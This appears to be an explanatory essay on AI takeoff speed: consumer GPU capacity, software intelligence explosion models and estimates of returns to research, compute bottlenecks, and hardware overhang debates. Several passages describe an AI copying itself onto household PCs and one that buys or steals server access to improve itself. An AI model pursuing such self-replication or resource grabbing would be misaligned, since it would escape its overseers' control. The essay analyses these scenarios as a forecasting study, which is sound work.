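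When 5% of a job is sequential, a hundred machines finish it about 17 times faster than one, and a million machines only 20 times faster. Amdahl's law, which gives these figures, overstates the speedup because it ignores the time machines spend communicating. It also assumes a job of fixed size. A million machines may not finish a given experiment much sooner than a hundred would, but they could analyse far more experiments.

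Rewriting a computer program is unusually easy to divide among many AI agents. In *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust*, Thomas, Müller and Karten (2026) describe how more than 2,000 agents translated their company's software into another programming language in two weeks, using over 200 billion tokens. The agents first worked out which parts of the program depended on which others. They could check their work against the old version, and they needed little discussion, about eight messages per agent. This is the company's own account. The agents used a large model on the company's servers, so the example is evidence about dividing work, not about household hardware.

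Long reasoning is hard to split across machines when each step depends on the one before. An RTX 5090 running a 15-gigabyte model takes at least 2.3 hours to write a million-token chain of reasoning, and adding more cards would not shorten that time. A Rubin data-centre chip reads its memory about 11 times faster and could finish in around 12 minutes.

Sharing what the copies learn also takes a lot of computation. If each of a million copies wrote one page a day on what it had found, at about 500 tokens a page, they would produce 500 million tokens a day. A gaming card that reads 2,000 tokens a second would need almost three days to read one day's pages, and they would not fit in the model's context window anyway. The copies would have to rely on summaries, as large human organisations do, and a summary may omit a detail that another copy needed.

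A million copies of the same 15-gigabyte model also contain no more knowledge than one copy. They tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority vote among them corrects occasional errors but not those that most copies share. Developers could train the copies as specialists in different subjects, which would increase the group's total knowledge. Solving a problem that requires two specialities would still depend on how well the specialists communicate.

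Human groups offer some evidence on both sides. In 1999 more than 50,000 people played a game of chess against Kasparov by voting on their moves. He won, but he found the game very hard, and the crowd played far better than most of its members could have done alone. It did so largely by following the analysis of a few strong young players, who found the best moves. The other voters helped mainly by recognising good arguments.

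A million small copies could therefore outdo a much larger model at searching for software bugs or screening possible medicines, because these tasks split into separate parts and their results are easy to check. The copies are a poor substitute for the larger model when a problem needs an idea that none of them can have.

### How much consumer hardware is there?

Nobody has counted the suitable gaming cards, so any figure is a guess. Suppose households have 100 million gaming PCs in use, and 3% of them have a card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory. If each card performs about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, those 3 million cards could reach about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in total.

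At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips had as much computing power as 15.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so the 3 million best gaming cards have about 4% of the AI chips' total capacity. SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre has 550,000 newer chips, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. Each is roughly 12 times as fast as an RTX 5090 gaming card, so the site has the computing power of more than 6 million of those cards.

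The other 97 million PCs together have about a quarter of the capacity of the AI chips, if a typical one has a card with 8 gigabytes of memory and a speed of 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. But a card with 8 gigabytes can hold only a small model or a small piece of a large one, and owners also switch their machines off and use them for games. If a tenth of the 3 million best cards were available at any moment, they could run 300,000 copies of a 30-billion-parameter model. Those copies would use a small share of the world's computing power and would make up a very large workforce if each one is capable enough to be useful.

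An AI that spread by itself would also have to install and maintain those copies. Institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute have found that, in simplified test environments, models can carry out many of the individual steps needed to copy themselves. These tests largely leave out the owners and defences that real computers have, so success in them is weak evidence that a model could keep even a few copies running outside a test.

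## Can AI research accelerate itself on a fixed stock of chips?

An AI that cannot get more chips can still become more capable by improving its own software. Each improvement lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones, who can look for the next improvement. But improvements get harder to find, because researchers usually make the easy ones first. If the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements, progress keeps accelerating without new hardware. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion.

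*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the two forces with an imaginary computer that has room for one AI researcher. The researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the computer can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

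Now suppose that each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and the whole series adds up to eight months. By this arithmetic, efficiency becomes infinite at that point. In reality, some physical limit would stop it earlier.

The returns to research, r, measure which force is stronger. They are the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r stays constant:

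efficiency is proportional to (total research)ʳ

Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. When AI does all the research, the workforce has also doubled in the meantime, which halves the time needed:

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, while at r = 1.2 each takes 11% less time.

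Efficiency can still grow very fast over a year when r is below 1. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.8, efficiency doubles six times in under ten months, a 64-fold gain. If r is 1.2 instead, efficiency in the model becomes infinite in a little over nine months.

The number of chips strongly affects how fast acceleration starts, though it is not part of the condition for acceleration. Eth and Davidson estimate that the chips needed to train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. One gaming card can run perhaps dozens of copies of a small model. If a thousand human researchers take six months to double efficiency, then by simple proportion 50 AIs that each do one person's work would take ten years. At r = 1.2, the whole acceleration would take about 90 years.

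Doubling the workforce also does not double the speed of research in practice. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden allowed for this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work, and progress depends on experiments as well as on thinking. Davidson and Houlden therefore multiply the exponent by a factor p, for which their middle estimate is 0.3:

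time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Each doubling now takes 5% longer than the last at r = 0.8 and 3% less time at r = 1.2. The threshold is still r = 1, but the acceleration is much gentler. With a first doubling of one month and r = 1.2, the model reaches infinity after about 29 months instead of nine.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of people improving it has grown. Eth and Davidson roughly estimate an r of about 4 for algorithms in general, because the median algorithm for large problems improved by 28% a year while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in America grew by about 7% a year. They advise readers to take this estimate with "an especially large grain of salt".

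They trust the data on image recognition more. Epoch AI estimated r at 1.4 for that field, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of planning under constraints), 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing AIs need, and 3.5 for the SAT problems discussed earlier.

Eth and Davidson then raised the figure to between 1 and 4, their best guess for AI software, because these estimates leave out improvements made after the main training and most of the value of new abilities. But all of this progress happened while researchers were getting more and faster chips every year, so they lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips. That range gives little reason to favour either side of the threshold.

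In an extreme example from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them. Ability would then stop rising on a fixed stock of chips, however many new algorithms the AI researchers found. Nobody claims that real algorithms are quite like this, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest gains grew with scale, which suggests that some algorithms are partly like this.

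Davidson and Houlden made a similar series of adjustments, which shows how much judgement goes into the final number:

| Step | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, training efficiency only | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models further after the main training | 4 |
| Experiment compute no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines to design for | 1.7 |
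| Easy improvements run out before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

The doubling in the second row is based on small experiments and studies of human productivity. Without it, the same steps would give about 0.6, and progress would slow. Davidson and Houlden treat anything from 0.4 to 3.6 as possible.

They also estimated how much software progress would speed up at the start. They imagined replacing every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much research labour, but by their formula software progress would be only 15 times as fast, because of duplicated work and the shortage of experiments. They chose a more cautious middle estimate of eight times as fast.

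Davidson and Houlden put these ranges into a simulation, along with Forethought's estimate of how far software is from its limits. In about 60% of runs, at least three years of AI progress at recent rates happened within one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years' worth did. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

Tadepalli collects the published estimates in a table and adds his own. The main ones are:

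| Estimate | Basis | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields, adjusted for fixed hardware | none given | 0.5–2 |
| Davidson and Houlden for Forethought | Image recognition, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
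| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models lies entirely above 1. Language models are the most relevant field, but computing power also grew very fast there, so an estimate made by crediting all the gains to researchers is probably too high for a fixed stock of chips.

### Why cheaper AI researchers may not be enough

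Using a single number for r assumes that research labour is interchangeable, so that enough weak researchers could replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli thinks this is wrong for AI research. Alec Radford led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and it is hard to believe that any number of first-year students could have done his work.

Tadepalli therefore divides AI research into many tasks and tracks capability, the share of the tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much work a given number of chips can do on those tasks. He finds that an explosion needs both to improve fast enough.

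Suppose research consists of ten equally necessary tasks and AI can do nine of them. If AI becomes a million times more efficient, those nine take almost no time, but people still have to do the tenth, which limits how fast research can go. If AI instead learns to do the tenth task without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to cover ten tasks rather than nine, and the total work they can do has not grown.

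He calculates a separate return for each quantity, and both must exceed 1. The return on efficiency is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year by his pooled estimate, and staff at leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, so the return is 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure, since nobody has published a full list of the tasks in AI research. Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes with 50% success. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software rather than more computing power. From the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, he estimates that each doubling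 automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

He then compares the rate at which the human share shrinks with the growth in research staff, allowing for how easily one task can make up for another. He gets a return on capability of 3.45, which means that doubling the total research done so far would multiply the ceiling that human-only tasks put on research by about 11. That ceiling limits research only if there is enough AI labour to reach it.

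Both returns are above 1, but the one for efficiency only just. Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs from the ranges in the published evidence and counted how often each condition held:

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so progress explodes | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither improves fast enough | 7% |

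The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that he chose to cover the evidence. He warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion, since the data are too poor to support a precise probability. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of the draws.

The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, while 85% of the fastest fifth did. One of the four pooled sources counts only improvements that help equally at every scale, which come to 9% a year. With that source alone, the return would be about 0.1. That measure is too strict for a data centre, which can also use methods that work best at large scale, but it fits an AI on a small machine better.

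The staff figures mostly begin in late 2022, but his main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025, so the periods also do not match. His model always leaves some share of the tasks to people, so it does not cover the fully automated research that Eth and Davidson start from. It also treats an AI with better judgement than any human about which ideas to pursue as only a more efficient AI.

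Tadepalli counts only the computing power that runs the AI researchers. He leaves out the compute for training new models and testing ideas, which is the most important omission for a fixed stock of chips. He says that compute for experiments may be one of the biggest obstacles to an explosion.

### How far can thinking replace experiments?

Researchers can't tell from reasoning alone whether a new way of training a network will work, so they test their ideas, and most tests need chips. If a million AIs doing research share the chips that a thousand people used before, each gets a thousandth as much computing power for experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to describe how well one input, such as research labor, can replace another, such as chips.

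Suppose a laboratory employs researchers and rents chips, and the price of chips falls by half relative to wages. If the laboratory keeps the same number of chips per researcher, because each researcher can use only that many, the elasticity is 0. If it doubles the number, so that chips take up the same share of its budget as before, the elasticity is 1. If it quadruples the number, the elasticity is 2, and the laboratory is evidently using chips to do work that would otherwise have needed people.

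Below 1, a fixed number of chips puts a ceiling on the speed of research, however many researchers there are. The standard formula is:

speed = (½ × chipsᵖ + ½ × researchersᵖ)^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/elasticity

This p is unrelated to the factor for parallel work above. Both inputs start at 1, and the halves mean that they matter equally at first. Keeping the chips at 1 while research labour grows gives these speeds:

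| Elasticity | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | about 5 times | about 6 times |
| 0.83 | about 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | about 18 times | about 1,000 times |
| 1 | about 32 times | no ceiling |

Epoch AI used an elasticity of 0.7, an estimate for workers and machines in American manufacturing. It concluded that with this elasticity a software explosion would end before efficiency improved tenfold.

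In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity for AI research itself. They collected figures on staff, wages, computing power and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Then they checked how research compute per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to staff.

The estimated elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers was 2.58. As computing power became much cheaper, the companies bought so much more of it that wages made up a smaller share of their costs. On this estimate, chips and researchers can readily replace each other, and a shortage of chips would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

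However, the companies' largest models also grew enormously over the same years, so an experiment that was large by the standards of 2016 would have been tiny in 2024. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation, replacing raw computing power with the number of experiments near the size of the largest training run. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. An elasticity of 0 would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

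The two answers differ because each computing operation became cheaper, but a near-frontier experiment needed so many more operations that it became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing. If we use the price of an operation, this suggests that computing can replace other inputs, since companies bought more of it as it became relatively cheap. If we use the price of an experiment, it suggests that companies cannot do without computing, since they spent a larger share on it even as it became more expensive.

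The estimate of 2.58 applies if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, and the estimate near 0 applies if they have to test ideas at close to full size. In the second case, Whitfill and Wu find that an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. They think this is implausible, partly because human researchers alone could then have caused an explosion.

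Some evidence suggests that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. But small experiments can also mislead. The advantage of transformers over LSTMs grows with scale, so somebody who compared the two at a single small size would have badly underestimated transformers.

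Whitfill and Wu's data cannot settle the matter. They had a figure for the ratio of research compute to training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, and assumed a ratio of one to three for every company and year. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, which is what the second calculation is about. A later Epoch AI estimate, cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The definitions may differ, but the gap between the two figures is very large. Whitfill and Wu also had only 27 observations, and estimated many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources.

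### Davidson's case against the bottleneck

Davidson answers the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He thinks estimates from manufacturing are a poor guide to AI research. They usually come from cases in which the ratio of workers to machines changed about twofold, while an explosion would change the ratio of AI labour to chips by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of more workers rather than cleverer or faster ones. In one survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if all their colleagues were as good as the best one.

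Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, because businesses eventually reorganise to use more of whatever is plentiful. A factory may need years to do this, but Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AIs might reorganise their research within days or weeks. They could also turn to methods that need few large experiments, such as better tools and instructions for existing models, and an explosion requires only one such method to keep working.

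Davidson's most direct argument is that the ceilings in the table are implausibly low. With an elasticity of 0.71, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only six times faster. He finds any ceiling below ten implausible and doubts even one of 30. Such researchers could find bugs before an experiment starts, stop failing experiments early, choose better ideas and make every part of the system more efficient. He concludes that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

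This conclusion rests on his judgement and on conversations with AI researchers, since nobody has observed a laboratory with unlimited labour. He accepts that a sceptic could reasonably defend a low ceiling. Interviews for the forecasting project AI 2027 slightly support his view. The researchers interviewed guessed that with a tenth of their computing power they would work 40% more slowly. At that rate, ten times as many people sharing the same chips would get six times as much done. But the researchers were guessing about a tenfold change, and a million AIs sharing a company's chips would be far outside their experience.

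Davidson also argues that progress depends on the number of experiments rather than on raw computing power. When algorithms become twice as efficient, researchers can run twice as many experiments at the same level of ability. One objection is that developers use the same gains to improve the largest models, so the number of experiments near the frontier does not rise. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

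If he is right about those numbers, Whitfill and Wu's assumption of a constant ratio is probably wrong. But steady progress in that decade does not prove that large experiments are unnecessary. Growth in the number of researchers may have made up for having fewer large experiments, and some of the measured progress may have come from scale alone.

AIs doing research also compete with their experiments for the same chips. Davidson mentions that an unlimited number of AIs could in principle do without experiments by working through a neural network's calculations in their heads, but he adds that this would not be feasible in practice. The AIs would themselves run on chips, and would need vastly more of them than the experiments do.

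Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite these bottlenecks. He defines it as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. Effective training compute is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. It has recently grown about tenfold a year, so the increase would equal at least five years of progress. His estimate is compatible with Davidson and Houlden's figures of 60% for three years of progress and 20% for ten, although they assumed an elasticity of exactly 1 and therefore no ceiling.

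He also argues that an elasticity of 0.83 would hardly matter in the early stages, when AI labour is up to a thousand times the human contribution. By the formula, a thousandfold increase in labour makes research about 10 times faster at 0.83 and 32 times faster at 1. Both are large accelerations, but a process that takes three months at an elasticity of 1 would take more than nine at 0.83.

### The time needed to retrain

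An AI that discovers a better training method does not benefit from it until someone trains a model with it, and training a leading model takes months. If each generation is only somewhat better than the last and has to be trained from scratch, training time limits the pace of progress, even if the AIs doing the research think a thousand times faster than people.

Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. Developers can improve a finished model with better tools, better instructions and short additional training. Future AIs might also learn to modify parts of an existing network directly. Developers can also use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. Suppose training takes two months and efficiency improves 30-fold. A developer could make the next run a third as long and still have a tenfold gain left to improve the model.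 If every run were a third as long as the one before, all the runs, including the first, would take only three months in total.

Using part of each software gain to shorten training runs leaves less of it to improve ability. Davidson and Houlden also simulated this case, with models that have to be retrained, and again broadly concluded that three years of progress in one year is likely and ten years of progress is unlikely. It is unknown whether training runs can keep getting shorter in practice, because developers have mostly used their efficiency gains to build better models. Some of the work, such as testing whether a model can carry out a task lasting weeks, may also be hard to speed up.

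The delay is far more serious on cheap hardware. A top gaming card would take 270 years to train a 30-billion-parameter model, and training methods would have to become about 1,600 times more efficient to cut that to two months. An AI confined to one gaming PC would therefore depend almost entirely on improvements that need no retraining, at least until it found a very different way of learning.

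### Does the loop run today?

AI already contributes to AI research. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1%. Efficiency improves by that much about every four days at Tadepalli's rate of 2.5-fold a year, so the contribution was tiny. It remains an open question how quickly such contributions will grow as models improve.

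Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists and researchers, including Whitfill and Wu, tried to answer it in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026. They measure ability in points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and follow one point around the loop:

- One extra point raises research effort by some percentage, which is the unknown.
- Each 1% of additional research effort eventually improves algorithmic efficiency by about 1%, since both have been growing about threefold a year.
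- Each 1% of additional efficiency raises the next model's score by about 0.065 points.

The loop sustains itself if a one-point gain leads to at least one more point, which requires each point to raise research effort by about 1 ÷ 6.5, or 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make the company's research about 15% more productive to meet that threshold.

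Cunningham and his colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers, and one had found that it slowed experienced programmers down. By 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

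The fourfold figure comes from a survey that Anthropic published with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and his colleagues think the figure is very likely too high. In METR's own survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. A twofold gain would be only about 4% a point. Research output also rises by less than people's speed at their tasks, because it depends partly on experiments.

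So the loop probably did not sustain itself on average over that period. It could still be doing so now, or start to soon, because the benefit of each additional point appears to be rising and an average over 16 points would hide a recent increase. The calculation also assumes a return to research of 1, which could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

The laboratories have published other signs of acceleration, all self-reported. Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compared its models' choices with its researchers' at points where a research project could go in different directions. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the models of 2025. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, because AI makes it easy to write more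 code than a problem needs. The comparison of choices is more relevant, because many people expected judgement about what to try next to be the last research skill AI would learn. However, outsiders cannot check how Anthropic selected and scored the cases.

Anthropic has also divided its model development into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each one. It published only overall shares, so Tadepalli could not use the ratings to test his estimate of capability. Independent researchers also cannot measure the loop properly, because they don't know how laboratories divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers.

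Progress could also come in spurts. Cunningham and his colleagues expect AI to help most where it can check the result quickly, such as making existing code run faster. If code already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfecting it can at most double its speed. By Amdahl's law, speeding up one stage of a calculation also helps little once the other stages take up most of the time.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. It did not say how large the share had become. A company that is adding chips can use more of them to run AI researchers without cutting its experiments, but on a fixed stock, any chip running an AI researcher can't be used to test that researcher's ideas.

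## What would cheap hardware change about a fast takeoff?

The fewer chips each AI needs, the more copies a given stock of chips can run. If the first human-level AI needs 10,000 chips, a company with a million chips can run 100 copies. If it needs one chip, the same company can run a million copies as soon as the program works. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines an overhang as a situation where enough computers to run many powerful AIs already exist when somebody develops the software. Without an overhang, the first powerful AI would be very expensive and stay rare for a while.

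Other writers use the term differently. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* applies it whenever a new algorithm can use existing computers far more efficiently than before. *Taboo "compute overhang"* criticizes researchers' use of several conflicting definitions and suggests that an overhang exists if developers could quickly enlarge the largest training runs. The AI Impacts definition is the most useful for cheap hardware because it concerns the number of copies.

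Few AI chips are idle today. The journalist Albergotti reported in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (2026) that several leading laboratories feared they had bought too little computing power. But an overhang only requires that somebody can divert chips from other uses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Whoever ran a much better program could outbid many current users of the rest.

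The current AI boom began with a diversion of this kind. Before ChatGPT, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games (Newman, 2026, *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*). The factories could switch to AI chips quickly, and the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 1,000-fold since the start of 2022.

### Growth before any new factory

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design an even better machine, starting an "intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much further ability an AI gains from each improvement it makes to itself. He compared this return to k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces in a nuclear reactor. If k is 0.5, one unit of improvement leads to another half unit, then a quarter,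 and the total levels off at two units. If k is above 1, the improvements keep growing. The estimates in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (9% a point, when 15% would sustain the loop) correspond to a k of about 0.6.

The time each round takes matters as much as k. The first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that come out late. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

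In Yudkowsky's fast scenario, an AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals access to many more servers. It can use these gains immediately to improve itself further, whereas a new chip factory would take years to build. By the time the quick gains run out, the AI is clever enough to invent faster ways of making processors. Cheap hardware would let the AI improve more before it has to wait for anything physical.

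Yudkowsky's evidence that k could be well above 1 comes mainly from human evolution. Our ancestors' brains kept improving without each step taking ever longer to evolve. People later invented farming, science and computers, but could not use them to enlarge or speed up their own brains, the way an AI could. Yudkowsky called his summary of the evolutionary evidence "incredibly oversimplified".

### Hanson's reply

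The economist Robin Hanson had already argued against such a sudden takeoff in an exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that keeps using its tools to improve its tools until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. He asked why anyone should believe such a business plan.

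The closest real case Hanson knew of was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who realised by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools never made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few great ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

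Yudkowsky answered that the outcome depends on how quickly a competitor's work makes it better at the next round of work. An AI that improves its own program becomes a better engineer, whereas a better computer mouse did not make Engelbart's engineers much smarter. Hanson did not see why AIs would gain more from early success than human teams with good tools do.

Hanson also listed conditions that let one competitor get far ahead of the others, such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices, or information that rarely leaks. The evidence since then is mixed. One design change, from LSTMs to transformers, accounts for most of the gain in training efficiency that Gundlach's team could explain. But information has leaked quickly, and open-weight models have recently been only months behind the best closed ones. Cheap hardware would let a small team get ahead without much money, but it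 would let thousands of others copy the team's method as soon as it leaked.

### Why a later takeoff might be more sudden

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, argued that the speed of takeoff depends on whether hardware or a lack of ideas had been the obstacle to AI. Sandberg summarised the argument in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is the obstacle, researchers will build human-level AI as soon as they can afford a computer just big enough to run it. They will have little computing power left for extra copies, so growth will at first be only as fast as hardware growth.

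If the obstacle to superintelligent AI is a missing idea, chips will keep improving while researchers look for it. By the time somebody finds it, computers will be far more powerful than the program requires, and thousands of copies could start work at once. Shulman and Sandberg therefore expected a takeoff to be gradual if it came early and sudden if it came late, and thought it hard to argue coherently for a late, gradual takeoff.

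They saw signs that a lack of ideas was the main obstacle. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, without a comparable improvement in AI. More people might not help much either, since 10,000 people working for one year probably can't beat 1,000 people working on the same problem for ten.

Deep learning has weakened the first half of their argument, because training a neural network takes far more computation than running it. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is enough for the model to generate 30 trillion tokens. If training took 90 days, the same chips could then run about 77,000 copies, each at 50 tokens a second, as long as they had enough memory. So even if training an AI took every available chip, there would be an overhang once it was trained.

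Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, offered a simple formula for these disputes in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that people and AIs put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. A hardware overhang lowers recalcitrance because an AI can become more capable just by moving to more chips. *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's chapter on takeoff, describes a "crossover" point, after which most of the effort to improve the AI comes from the AI itself. From then on, each gain in intelligence also increases the effort behind the next one.

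One participant in *Superintelligence 6* objected that a hardware overhang and the large stock of existing text for an AI to learn from can each help only once, and that both were probably already used up. If so, a fast takeoff would require an enormous increase in effort. The objection is reasonable for today's language models, whose developers already use vast amounts of text and as many chips as they can get. It is weaker for a new kind of program that needs few chips, since it could use all the data centres that companies built for earlier models.

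### Byrnes's new algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who made the gaming-PC estimate, expects a program of that kind. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year without human help. He thinks a different learning algorithm with a fairly simple core will do this. His evidence is the human brain, whose design has to fit in a small genome. Evolution had little time to change that design after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, yet humans with the same brain design went on to invent farming, computers and rockets.

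Byrnes thinks one gaming card would be enough even to train such an AI from scratch, using a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a thousandth of that is about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which would take an RTX 5090 about three years at full speed. He expects researchers to use something like ten H100 data-centre chips instead. Those could finish in about 23 days, though his own guess is a couple of weeks.

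Byrnes expects that once the new kind of AI can do anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 person-years of further research. The forecasting project AI 2027 assumes millions of person-years for the same step with language models. Byrnes expects the step to take at most two years, and thinks a single training run might produce first impressive abilities and then superintelligence within a week. He expects recalcitrance, Bostrom's term for how hard a system is to improve, to be so low that takeoff will be fast even if AI does none of the research.

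This depends on how the new AI learns. Language models learn mostly by imitating human text, which quickly makes them useful but leaves them with less to learn from as they approach the limits of human knowledge. Byrnes compares his hypothetical AI to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled player, but little more to get it far beyond that. Developers could also enlarge the new AI, speed it up and copy it.

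He expects very little warning, because a program that does nothing better than language models attracts neither attention nor customers, and its developers could buy the few chips they need without selling anything. He guesses that the new algorithm will arrive in 5 to 25 years. One reader replied that if language models fail to reach human level, there is no compelling reason to expect a much better method within a decade, since neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its algorithm.

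### Would the first version be small?

The strongest reply to *Foom & Doom 1* came from another commenter, who argued that the first working version of any new method is inefficient. It might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime of learning, and researchers would then take years to make it efficient. The commenter expected that, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody with a much larger cluster would have trained a worse version that could automate much of AI research.

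The delay could happen even if the core method were simple. The commenter thought a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet they took many years to develop. Developers could also combine an early version of the new method with imitation of human text, which would make it useful sooner and spread the takeoff over a longer period.

The commenter thought AlphaZero progressed more slowly than Byrnes suggests. They estimated that each tenfold increase in computation improved the program by two to four standard deviations, a measure of how much players typically differ in skill. Going from a skilled player to far above the best human, a distance of about 5.5 standard deviations, would then take 30 to 300 times as much computation. For AIs in general, the commenter expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of top humans. At that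 rate, the same distance would take nearly 40,000 times as much computation.

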